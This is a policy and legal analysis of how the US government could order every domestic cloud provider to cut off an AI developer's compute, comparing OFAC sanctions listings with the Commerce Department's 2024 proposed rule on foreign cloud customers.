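# Government orders that make every domestic cloud provider cut off a customer

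## What a cutoff across all providers is meant to do

A government-ordered cutoff legally requires every cloud provider in a jurisdiction to refuse or stop serving a particular customer or class of customers. When the customer develops artificial intelligence, the purpose is to deny it the computing power it needs to train and run its models. Any provider can already turn a customer away by its own decision (a voluntary refusal), but the customer can then go to a competitor. An order that binds all the competitors prevents this within one country. How much computing power a determined developer would still have depends on the law the government uses, how well providers can recognise the customer, what machines the customer owns, and who will rent to it abroad. The United States matters most because its firms own most of the world's AI computing power and its sanctions and export-control laws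 are the most developed.

### How AI developers get computing power

Computing power for AI, which developers call "compute", comes mainly from specialised chips called accelerators, housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Few developers can pay for such a data centre up front, so most rent compute, usually through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). An IaaS customer rents processors, storage and networks over the internet and runs its own software on them.

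The largest cloud providers are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the biggest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who holds the world's AI chips, counts five in the United States: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Meta is the only one without a cloud business, and it rents computing power from other companies. Smaller cloud providers that specialise in AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are often called neoclouds. AI developers can also rent out computing power. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its data centres, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

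A reseller buys capacity from one provider and sells it to someone else. Large companies do this too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft gets some compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. The firm that runs the machines may then know only the reseller's name, so the effectiveness of an order to cut off a named developer depends on the reseller's records.

The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for large-scale systems, which corresponds to a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick, as 1,979 trillion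 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 19 months to perform 10²³ operations. A run a thousand times larger would take one chip some 1,600 years, or 20,000 chips about a month. Real runs take longer because chips operate well below their rated speed.

The chips in a large run have to exchange intermediate results continually, so fast networks must link them, usually within one site or a few closely connected ones. Thousands of unconnected chips scattered among small accounts are a poor substitute. This helps a government trying to stop the very largest runs, because few providers can offer such a cluster. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts. Smaller runs are much harder to stop, because a great many firms can rent out two hundred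 H100s, which could perform 10²³ operations in about three days at their rated speed.

The leading developers now use far more compute than any one cluster provides. Epoch AI estimated their compute at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which count other chips by their peak 8-bit speed. The figures below are medians with wide error bars (Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million) and cover research, training and running finished models.

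| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Main source of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Owns most of it |

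A cutoff would affect the developers in this table very differently. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, though both have reportedly considered investing in their own. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026.

### Why one refusal is not enough

A developer refused by one provider can look for computing power elsewhere. The five developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the stock for other uses. Epoch AI similarly judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

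Most capacity at other providers is already in use, so a large developer cannot count on finding a replacement quickly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. With chips this scarce, a single provider's refusal may delay a large customer by months, though a small customer looking for a few hundred chips would probably lose only days.

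An order to all providers prevents the customer from switching to another domestic provider, including the small firms that a voluntary arrangement among the largest providers would not cover. It does not cover machines that the customer owns.

### Three kinds of target

The law treats customers differently according to who they are and who owns them.

A foreign customer is the easiest target. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, is meant for threats from abroad, and export controls are also aimed abroad. These powers can reach customers such as a Chinese laboratory that rents American chips.

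An American company with American owners is much harder to cut off. Powers aimed at foreigners mostly do not apply to it, so the government has to find another statute. The company can also raise constitutional claims in court that a foreign firm abroad usually cannot.

A customer can also be a company that is American on paper but foreign-owned, such as a Delaware corporation whose beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls it) lives in Shanghai. Foreign ownership may bring such a company within the powers that apply to foreigners. But the provider sees an American name and billing address, and unless someone has checked who owns or controls the company, neither the provider nor the government will know that those powers are available.

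### Who owns the machines, and where they stand

The five US hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. The share owned by all US firms must be higher, since this figure leaves out CoreWeave, SpaceX and every smaller American owner. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a count that excludes smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

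Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had earlier put the shares at about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, based on a list of 500 systems.

The figures of 71 and 72 are close only by coincidence. American hyperscalers commonly build data centres in other countries, and foreign firms can own machines on American soil. The two figures also cover different periods and come from different kinds of record. For a cutoff, the ownership figure indicates how much of the world's compute belongs to companies that Washington can command directly, while the location figure indicates how much is in places where American officials can enforce an order in person. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia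 counts towards the ownership figure but not the location figure, and whether an order covers it depends on the statute behind the order.

The share of American compute that providers rent out, and so could withhold from a customer, is smaller than either figure by an unknown amount. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers in proportions it does not publish, and Meta has never offered its chips for rent.

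The computing capacity outside the United States is still large. If it is 28% of Stanford HAI's world total, it comes to nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. This is a rough estimate of what foreign providers could in principle offer, and it includes capacity owned by American firms that an order might bind.

### Where the idea came from

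Interest in cloud providers as a point of control grew out of a gap in export law. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restriction covered the physical chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending a banking rule to compute providers. Banks must verify who their clients are. Under the proposal, compute providers would do the same for customers above a certain volume of computation, report those that matched a high-risk profile, and deny access to "entities of concern". Microsoft had already suggested a version of the idea. Egan and Heim also argued that renting is easier to control than selling. Once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or control how it is used, whereas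 a provider can end rented access and see how much each customer consumes. They concluded that the government should leave the cloud open to most Chinese customers and restrict the heavy users, because they thought a blanket ban would make American providers lose market share and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers.

A year later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, widened the proposal from export control to AI regulation in general. They proposed that providers secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by limiting or ending access. As precedents, they cited airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and banks, which act to stop illicit payments. Their examples of enforcement included refusing compute to a developer without a required licence and shutting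 down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, called for identity checks only on foreign cloud customers. Heim and colleagues also wanted records on domestic customers whose use reached frontier scale.

Both papers propose designs, and neither reports a trial. A cutoff's weakest point is that providers can observe only part of what a customer does. From billing and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The provider's own records could therefore be enough for an order triggered by the size of a training run, but an order triggered by what the model is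 for, or how dangerous it might be, would need other evidence. Heim and colleagues also conceded that the scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption", since developers could otherwise move to countries with laxer rules.

### Whether any government has done it

As of early December 2026, there were no known public reports of a government ordering every domestic cloud provider to cut off an AI developer because of what it was training, though such an order could have been issued confidentially. The United States came close to parts of this idea three times that year.

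The first episode began with a dispute over the terms on which the US military could use Anthropic's models. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's compute, both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the post would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which would have worked much like a cutoff even though the post didn't mention the cloud. But on 24 March a government lawyer conceded in court that the post had no legal effect, S&P Global reported. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was a separate matter.

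In June the US government used export-control powers against two finished models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order of 12 June to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June. The order was binding and took effect within hours, but it went to the developer and restricted who could use its products, and it did not affect Anthropic's own access to computing power.

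The third measure did concern training. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American chips through data centres in third countries, as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from training their best models on them. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule covers customers by country and names no developer. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access more broadly.

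## Sanctions: forbidding every US provider to serve a listed customer

The US government can order a cutoff of a foreign customer without a new law. Once the Treasury puts the customer on a sanctions list, American companies may not do business with it. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI model makers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

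### From emergency to listing

Before using IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Chief Justice John Roberts describes these steps in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on tariffs. His opinion also suggests that the emergency requirement barely limits a President in practice. Dozens of declared emergencies remain in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago, and Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one that the President wants to keep.

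The President next issues an executive order describing the conduct that can put someone on the list, and leaves the Treasury to choose the names. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), adds them to the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* (2024), a Federal Register rule that explains OFAC's procedures, describes this as the most common way OFAC uses its powers.

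One example is the cyber sanctions programme, which President Obama created in 2015 with Executive Order 13694 to target people who carry out serious cyberattacks from abroad. OFAC's rules for the programme are in part 578 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and OFAC reissued them in full in the Federal Register's *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022). The Treasury Secretary decides whom to list after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. A provider must stop dealing with a listed customer, even under a contract signed before the listing, when it learns of the listing or when the Federal Register publishes the notice, whichever comes first.

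### Why a listing works as a cloud cutoff

The cyber regulations forbid US persons to provide "funds, goods, or services" to a listed person or for that person's benefit. They don't mention cloud computing, but renting out processors is a service on any ordinary reading. OFAC's examples include legal, accounting, transportation and public relations services, followed by the words "or other services". The ban also covers receiving funds, so the provider can't take the customer's payments.

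Blocking also prevents a listed customer from recovering its unspent money and probably its files, which a customer can usually collect when a provider drops it by choice. The provider has to hold any prepaid balance in a blocked, interest-bearing account in the United States, and may not use it to settle the customer's unpaid bills. The customer's data, code and half-trained model are probably blocked too, since the regulations define property to include intangible property of every kind. If so, the provider could not let the customer download them without a licence from OFAC, and a developer with no other copy would lose its work as well as its access to the machines.

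A blocking order also covers chips that the customer owns but keeps in an American data centre. An order that only banned renting would leave those chips running. Under a blocking order, the data centre's operator may not supply the services that keep them working, and nobody may ship them out of the country. OFAC can also have them sold and put the proceeds in a blocked account.

OFAC sometimes uses its powers more narrowly. The 2024 rule in the Federal Register describes orders that block particular property while OFAC investigates its owner, and orders in which OFAC tells a company that a blocked person has a hidden interest in something the company holds. OFAC could use the second kind to tell a provider that an account in an unfamiliar name belongs to a listed developer.

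OFAC could also issue a directive that falls short of blocking. In 2014 it used such directives to restrict certain dealings in the debt and equity of companies in chosen sectors of the Russian economy. A similar directive could perhaps ban renting AI chips to a company without restricting the company's other business. This would be a new use of directives, since the examples in the rule mostly involve banks and financial assets.

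### Which companies must obey, and which customers they must refuse

The cyber regulations bind every "US person", a term that covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. It does not cover a subsidiary incorporated abroad. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia would fall under the ban if an American company or its branch ran it, but might not if a Malaysian subsidiary did. Even then, the regulations forbid US persons from providing services anywhere in the world, so the subsidiary would have to serve the customer without help from American staff or its American parent. That would be difficult for a cloud managed largely from the United States. A listing would probably cover most of the 71% of the world's AI computing power that the five American hyperscalers own.

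Providers must also refuse many customers who are not on any list. A company is blocked if one or more blocked persons own a combined 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, so two listed investors with 25% each are enough. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed developer owns half of company A, and company A owns half of company B, both companies are blocked, even though the developer's share of company B is only a quarter.

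This 50% rule makes sanctions usable against the Delaware company with an owner in Shanghai. Since June 2025 the cyber programme has allowed the Treasury to list only foreign persons, and the regulations treat any company organised under US law as a US person, whoever owns it. So OFAC can't list the Delaware company under this programme. It can list the Shanghai owner, if the owner meets the criteria, and the Delaware company is then blocked automatically. Limiting the programme to foreign persons probably made little practical difference, because the Congressional Research Service (2025) could not find a case of cyber sanctions against a domestic person.

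The rule's weakness is that it does not block a company when a listed owner holds 49%, even if that owner makes all the decisions. An owner who expects to be listed can also sell enough shares in advance to avoid the rule. OFAC can respond by listing the company by name, since the listing criteria include foreign companies that a blocked person controls, but it has to find the company first.

### Whether dangerous AI training meets the cyber criteria

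The listing criteria printed in the 2022 regulations are out of date. President Biden rewrote them in January 2025 in Executive Order 14144, whose text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*. President Trump then limited them to foreign persons in Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025).

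The main criterion covers "cyber-enabled activities" that come largely from abroad and have contributed to, or are reasonably likely to lead to, a threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy. Training a model easily counts as a cyber-enabled activity, because the regulations define the term as any act done mainly through computers or with their help. A training run that a foreign developer directs on rented American machines would also count as coming largely from abroad.

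The activity must also involve a particular kind of harm, or have it as its purpose. The order lists attacks on computers that support critical infrastructure, compromising the services that infrastructure provides, disruption of computers and networks, theft of money or information, election interference, and ransomware. A training run by itself does none of these, however dangerous the finished model may be. A developer that builds a model with strong hacking abilities and sells it as a general assistant probably does not meet this requirement, unless the government can show that the developer meant it for attacks.

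Some AI developers could still qualify because of how they obtained their technology. A company that hacked into an American laboratory and copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, would plainly have stolen intellectual property. A company that knowingly used weights someone else had stolen would also qualify if the government found that this use threatened American interests. The government would have a harder case against a company that opened accounts under false names and trained its own model on an American model's answers. The regulations define misappropriation to include obtaining something "under false pretenses", but the company could reply that answers sold to any paying customer are neither the laboratory's intellectual property nor confidential information. The 2025 rewrite made all these cases easier, because the earlier text required a "significant"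 threat and covered trade secrets without mentioning intellectual property in general.

A developer could also qualify by training a model for a hacking group. That would be technological support for the group's attacks, and the order covers anyone who has materially provided such support.

None of this applies to a developer whose only fault is training a model that might help people make biological weapons or might escape human control. To sanction that developer, the President would need a new executive order and probably a new emergency declaration, because IEEPA requires one for each new threat. Within the statute's limits, the order could cover any conduct the President chose, even if it was legal. One sensible criterion would be training above a set number of operations without specified safeguards. The government could use providers' records to prove the number of operations, but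 it would need other evidence that the safeguards were missing.

### Penalties for serving a listed customer

Civil liability under IEEPA is strict, so a provider can owe a penalty even if it did not know that the customer was blocked. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the sum at $250,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $377,700 by January 2025. A provider that sold $50 million of computing to a blocked customer could therefore face a civil penalty of $100 million. A wilful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals.

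OFAC reduces penalties for companies that screened their customers carefully and reported their own mistakes. But strict liability still gives providers a reason to check who owns a customer as well as the name on the account, and to refuse doubtful cases. As a result, some customers who are not blocked will lose service.

### Licences and wind-down periods

OFAC can license transactions that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. It issues a specific licence to a single applicant, while a general licence allows a class of transactions for anyone who meets its terms, without an application. The cyber regulations contain general licences for certain legal services, emergency medical care and official US government business, among other things, but none for commercial cloud hosting.

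A wind-down licence is a general licence that gives companies a limited time to finish or end their dealings with a listed customer. The regulations do not grant one automatically, so if OFAC issues nothing, providers have to stop at once. In the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training, an Nvidia H100 is rated at about half its 8-bit speed. At that rate, 40,000 of them would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A 30-day licence that let an AI developer keep its existing jobs running could therefore allow it to finish the training run that worried the government. A licence that let the developer retrieve its files would allow it to resume the run at a foreign provider. To stop training, OFAC would have to leave computing services out of the licence, or allow only the steps needed to shut them down safely.

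### Listing a person or banning a service to a country

Sanctions can also ban one type of service to everyone in a country, as in the 2024 ban on cloud-based business software for Russia. Unlike a listing, such a ban applies from the first day to companies the government has never heard of, including ones founded later, and providers need to know only where the customer is. It does not freeze anyone's property, and other services remain legal.

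A ban on training services for anyone in China would be hard to escape by founding a new Chinese company, a common way around a listing. Depending on the ban's wording, a Chinese developer could perhaps escape it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, whereas a listing would still apply to that subsidiary if the listed parent owned at least half of it. The country-wide ban would also cut off many harmless users, and Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that blanket restrictions would push China towards other suppliers. A government therefore has good reason to prefer a listing when it knows which developer it wants to stop, but a ban on the service is more useful against developers it can't identify.

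### What IEEPA does not allow

Two of the limits follow from the statute's foreign purpose. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property. OFAC defines "interest" broadly ("of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect"), so a foreign customer will almost always have one. The government mostly can't use the statute against an American developer with American owners, though it might try to rely on the developer's foreign lenders or shareholders.

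Congress also barred the President from regulating some subjects. One is personal communication that transfers nothing of value, an exemption that would not help a company buying millions of dollars of computing. Another is the import or export of "information or informational materials", which the President may not regulate even indirectly. This exemption applies regardless of format, and the statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. OFAC's cyber regulations list exemptions for personal communications, intelligence work and certain NASA activities, but not for informational materials. The omission should make no difference in court, because OFAC cannot give itself a power that Congress withheld from the President.

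Model weights can reasonably be considered informational materials, since they are a file of numbers and many developers publish theirs for anyone to download. But weights act more like software than like a book, and the statute excludes some exports subject to export controls. The argument is strongest for weights already published and weakest for secret weights sold to one buyer. No court appears to have decided the question.

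A training service is much easier to classify, because the provider is renting out machines and the weights do not exist until the run produces them. OFAC's Iran regulations limit the exemption to materials that are fully created and in existence at the time of the transaction. A court might not accept that limit, but a developer would still have to explain why renting processors counts as exporting information.

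The government would have the most difficulty using sanctions to stop a company from running a finished model for the public. In December 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked Commerce Department orders that used IEEPA to forbid internet hosting and other services for the video app TikTok. The judge found that the orders probably regulated informational materials and personal communications indirectly, and IEEPA exempts both. A listed company whose chatbot sends text to American readers could make a similar argument about the servers behind it. But TikTok's users were mostly exchanging their own videos, and the Commerce orders targeted one app, whereas a listing blocks all of a company's business. Still, the exemption seems more likely to protect running a finished model than training a new one, which suits a government mainly worried about training.

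### Whether the 2026 tariff ruling weakens sanctions

On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not allow the President to impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax.

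The majority's reasoning supports blocking sanctions, if anything. Roberts observed that "regulate" is one of nine verbs in the provision, and that each describes something a President might do in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". His examples of proper use included a ban on transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for three justices, counted 99 permitted actions by pairing each of the nine verbs with each of the eleven kinds of transaction that follow. She wrote that, apart from the one in dispute, none of these actions raises revenue and each lets the President restrict or control foreign commerce. Forbidding a cloud provider to deal with a foreign company is an action of that kind.

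A challenger would get more help from a part of the opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. There Roberts applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes, and he noted, as a point against the tariffs, that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's half-century. A developer might likewise argue that no President has used IEEPA to control AI training.

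I doubt this argument would work against an ordinary listing. The statute uses the word "prohibit", Presidents have used it to block foreign companies for decades, and only the reason for the listing would be new. The argument would be much stronger against an order that used minor foreign interests in American companies as grounds for requiring a government licence for every large training run in the country, because that would be a new kind of order with a very large economic effect.

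### A company listed on a Monday

A provider that checks its customers only against OFAC's SDN List can miss some whose property is blocked. On Monday 19 October 2026, OFAC blocked several Chinese venture capital funds, including two known as Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II, under a separate law against the theft of trade secrets (OFAC, *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026). It put the funds on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List rather than the SDN List. The same day, it issued a wind-down licence for transactions involving certain of the blocked entities. The 50% rule would not block a start-up merely because the funds held a small stake in it.

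Suppose that OFAC adds a foreign AI developer to the SDN List on Monday 1 March 2027, under the cyber programme and with no wind-down licence. A provider that sees the announcement that morning has to act that day. If the Federal Register publishes the notice on Thursday 4 March, every other provider's duty begins then at the latest, whether or not anyone there has read it. Under OFAC's general reporting rules, holders of blocked property have ten business days to report it, so they must report property blocked on 1 March by 15 March.

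| Provider's position | What it must do on learning of the listing | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips to the developer | Stop its jobs, close its access, and hold its prepaid money and stored files | The money and other blocked property, by 15 March |
| Rents to a company of which the developer owns 60% | The same, although that company is not on the list | The same, by 15 March |
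| Rents to a reseller that supplies the developer | End any service that benefits the developer | Any property in which the developer has an interest, by 15 March |
| Houses chips that the developer owns | Stop operating them and keep them where they are | The chips, by 15 March |
| Has no dealings with the developer | Refuse any new order from it or from companies it owns by half or more | Any transaction it rejects, within ten business days |

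The provider in the third row has the hardest job because it may not know that the reseller's customer is the listed developer. It still breaks the law if it continues the service. Providers that still hold blocked property on 30 June must report it again by 30 September each year.

A 30-day wind-down licence would move the stop date for the dealings it covered to 31 March. In the meantime, providers could not sign new contracts with the developer and would normally have to put any money they owed it into a blocked account. OFAC's wording of the licence would determine whether they could keep the developer's training jobs running until that date.

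## The Commerce Department's proposed rule on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would let the Commerce Secretary order every American cloud provider to stop serving a particular foreign customer, or all customers in a particular country. The order would affect only cloud accounts, whereas a sanctions listing also freezes a customer's money and files. Commerce has not put the proposal into force.

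The proposed rule goes back to *Executive Order 13984*, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them to steal data or break into other systems, and moving to new servers before investigators could get records from the provider. Trump told Commerce to write rules that would make providers of infrastructure as a service verify the identity of foreign customers, and that would let the Secretary ban or restrict accounts linked to hacking. The order relies on IEEPA and on the same national emergency as the cyber sanctions programme.

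Commerce had 180 days to propose these rules but took three years. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, noted that President Biden did not revoke the order when he revoked other Trump orders on taking office. He later added to it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, telling Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who train large AI models and to hold providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024.

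### Identifying foreign customers

The proposal would require every American provider to have a written "customer identification programme". The provider would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account. It would then determine which customers are foreign and verify their identities. The programme would have to state when the provider will refuse or close an account because it can't verify the customer. Providers would have to keep the records for two years after an account closes or the customer last uses it.

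American customers would supply the same information, but the provider would not have to verify it. If the customer is a company, the provider would also collect details of every beneficial owner and verify the foreign ones. The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The provider would therefore have to ask about the Delaware company's owner in Shanghai, even though the company is American. It would also have to identify an owner who holds 49% and makes all the decisions, whom OFAC's 50% rule misses.

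American resellers would count as providers and have the same duties. Foreign resellers would not, so an American provider would have to make sure that any foreign reseller it supplied ran an equivalent programme. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks by showing Commerce that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse of its services. Such a programme might catch hackers better than identity checks would, because hackers reveal themselves by what they do on the machines. It would be less useful for cutting off a customer, because a provider that had never checked its customers' identities would have trouble finding the one it had to refuse. Commerce could revoke the exemption to impose a special measure, but the provider would only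 then begin checking identities.

### Reporting large training runs

The proposal would also require providers to report any deal that they knew a foreign person might use to train a large AI model whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks and similar abuse, such as finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up access, and generating disinformation. General-purpose models in 2026 can do all of these to some degree, so which models the rule covered would depend mainly on technical conditions that Commerce was to publish separately.

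Under the provisional conditions in Executive Order 14110, a model met the definition if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would finish 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. A developer could have used a cluster half as fast, finished in about 23 days, and stayed outside the definition.

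The report would name the customer and its beneficial owners, and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, and the precautions against theft of the model's weights. Commerce gave examples of deals that would have to be reported. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer, partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. In another, the planned model is initially too small to report, but changes during training bring it within the definition.

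Providers would have to report within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it, or within 30 days of the deal if it was made through a foreign reseller. The proposal would not require them to wait for Commerce's reply before starting the run. At their rated 16-bit speed, 40,000 H100s need about 29 days for 10²⁶ operations. If the developer began such a run as soon as it signed the contract, Commerce might hear of it when it was half finished, or just after it ended if the deal went through a reseller.

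### Special measures

The Commerce Secretary would decide whether to impose a special measure, after consulting the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. An investigation could start within Commerce or after a referral from another agency or a cloud provider. The Secretary would then have to explain the grounds in a written, unclassified determination, and notify two committees of Congress within ten days.

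To act against one foreign person, the Secretary would need "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the person had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber-enabled activities, or of supplying services that others used that way. A single incident would probably not qualify. The Secretary would also have to consider how much of the person's business was legitimate and whether a milder measure would be enough.

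To act against a country, the Secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that a "significant number" of foreign persons there were using or supplying American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The proposal does not define "significant number". The Secretary would also consider how much malicious activity comes from the country and whether its government helps American investigators. A ban could then cover every customer in the country, including those with no connection to hacking.

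*Executive Order 13984* defines malicious cyber-enabled activities as acts not authorised by US law that "seek to compromise or impair" computer systems, networks or the information on them. Training an AI model is not such an act, even if the model is very good at hacking. So a provider would have to tell Commerce that a foreign developer was training a model that might be useful for hacking, but Commerce could not use a special measure against that developer unless the developer itself had a record of hacking.

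Commerce could avoid this problem with a measure against the developer's country. If it found that enough hackers in China were renting American servers, it could close the accounts of every AI laboratory in China without showing anything about their models. A laboratory could try to get around the measure by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, as it could with a country-wide sanctions ban. But the proposal also covers accounts that a provider maintains "for or on behalf of" a foreign person, and Commerce could argue that the subsidiary was acting for its parent.

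The Secretary could also set conditions on accounts instead of banning them outright. The proposal doesn't specify the conditions, but a cap on the number of AI chips per customer would seem to qualify. Such a cap would be similar to the limits on heavy users that Egan and Heim recommended in 2023. I think the power to set conditions is the proposal's most useful feature for controlling AI training, because a sanctions listing cannot easily block a company's large training runs without also blocking its payroll software.

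### How soon a measure would bind providers, and when it would end

The proposal is inconsistent about when a determination takes effect. In the introduction, it takes effect 30 days after publication, but under the text of the rule, the measure begins as soon as the Secretary issues the determination. No provider has to comply for the first 180 days under that text.

The longer delay looks like a drafting mistake. *Executive Order 13984* also has a 180-day delay, but it runs only once, from the day Commerce issues its final rules on identity checks. The proposed rule would start a new 180-day delay with every determination. Commerce could correct this in a final rule without a new executive order.

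The difference is very important for AI training. In 180 days, a developer with 40,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations at the chips' rated speed, enough for six runs of 10²⁶ operations each, and it would know from the published determination exactly how long it had. Even the 30-day version would leave time for one such run. In either case, the developer could copy its files to another provider before losing access.

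A special measure would expire 365 days after the determination unless the Secretary published a notice extending it. With a 180-day delay, the measure would bind providers for only about six months of that first year.

### Special measures and sanctions listings compared

| | Sanctions listing under the cyber programme | Special measure under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Available in December 2026 | Yes | No |
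| Who decides | Treasury Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Grounds | Cyber-enabled activity that threatens the United States and involves a listed kind of harm, such as theft of intellectual property | A pattern of using or supplying American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or a significant number of people in a country doing so |
| When providers must stop | On learning of the listing, or on its publication in the Federal Register if that is earlier | After 30 or 180 days |
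| Duration | Until OFAC removes the name or the programme ends | 365 days, unless extended |
| Customer's money and files | Frozen | Not frozen |
| Customer's own chips in an American data centre | The operator must stop running them | Probably unaffected |
| Companies the customer owns | Blocked automatically at 50% ownership | Covered if the account is for or on behalf of the customer |

The penalties are the same for both, because both rest on IEEPA.

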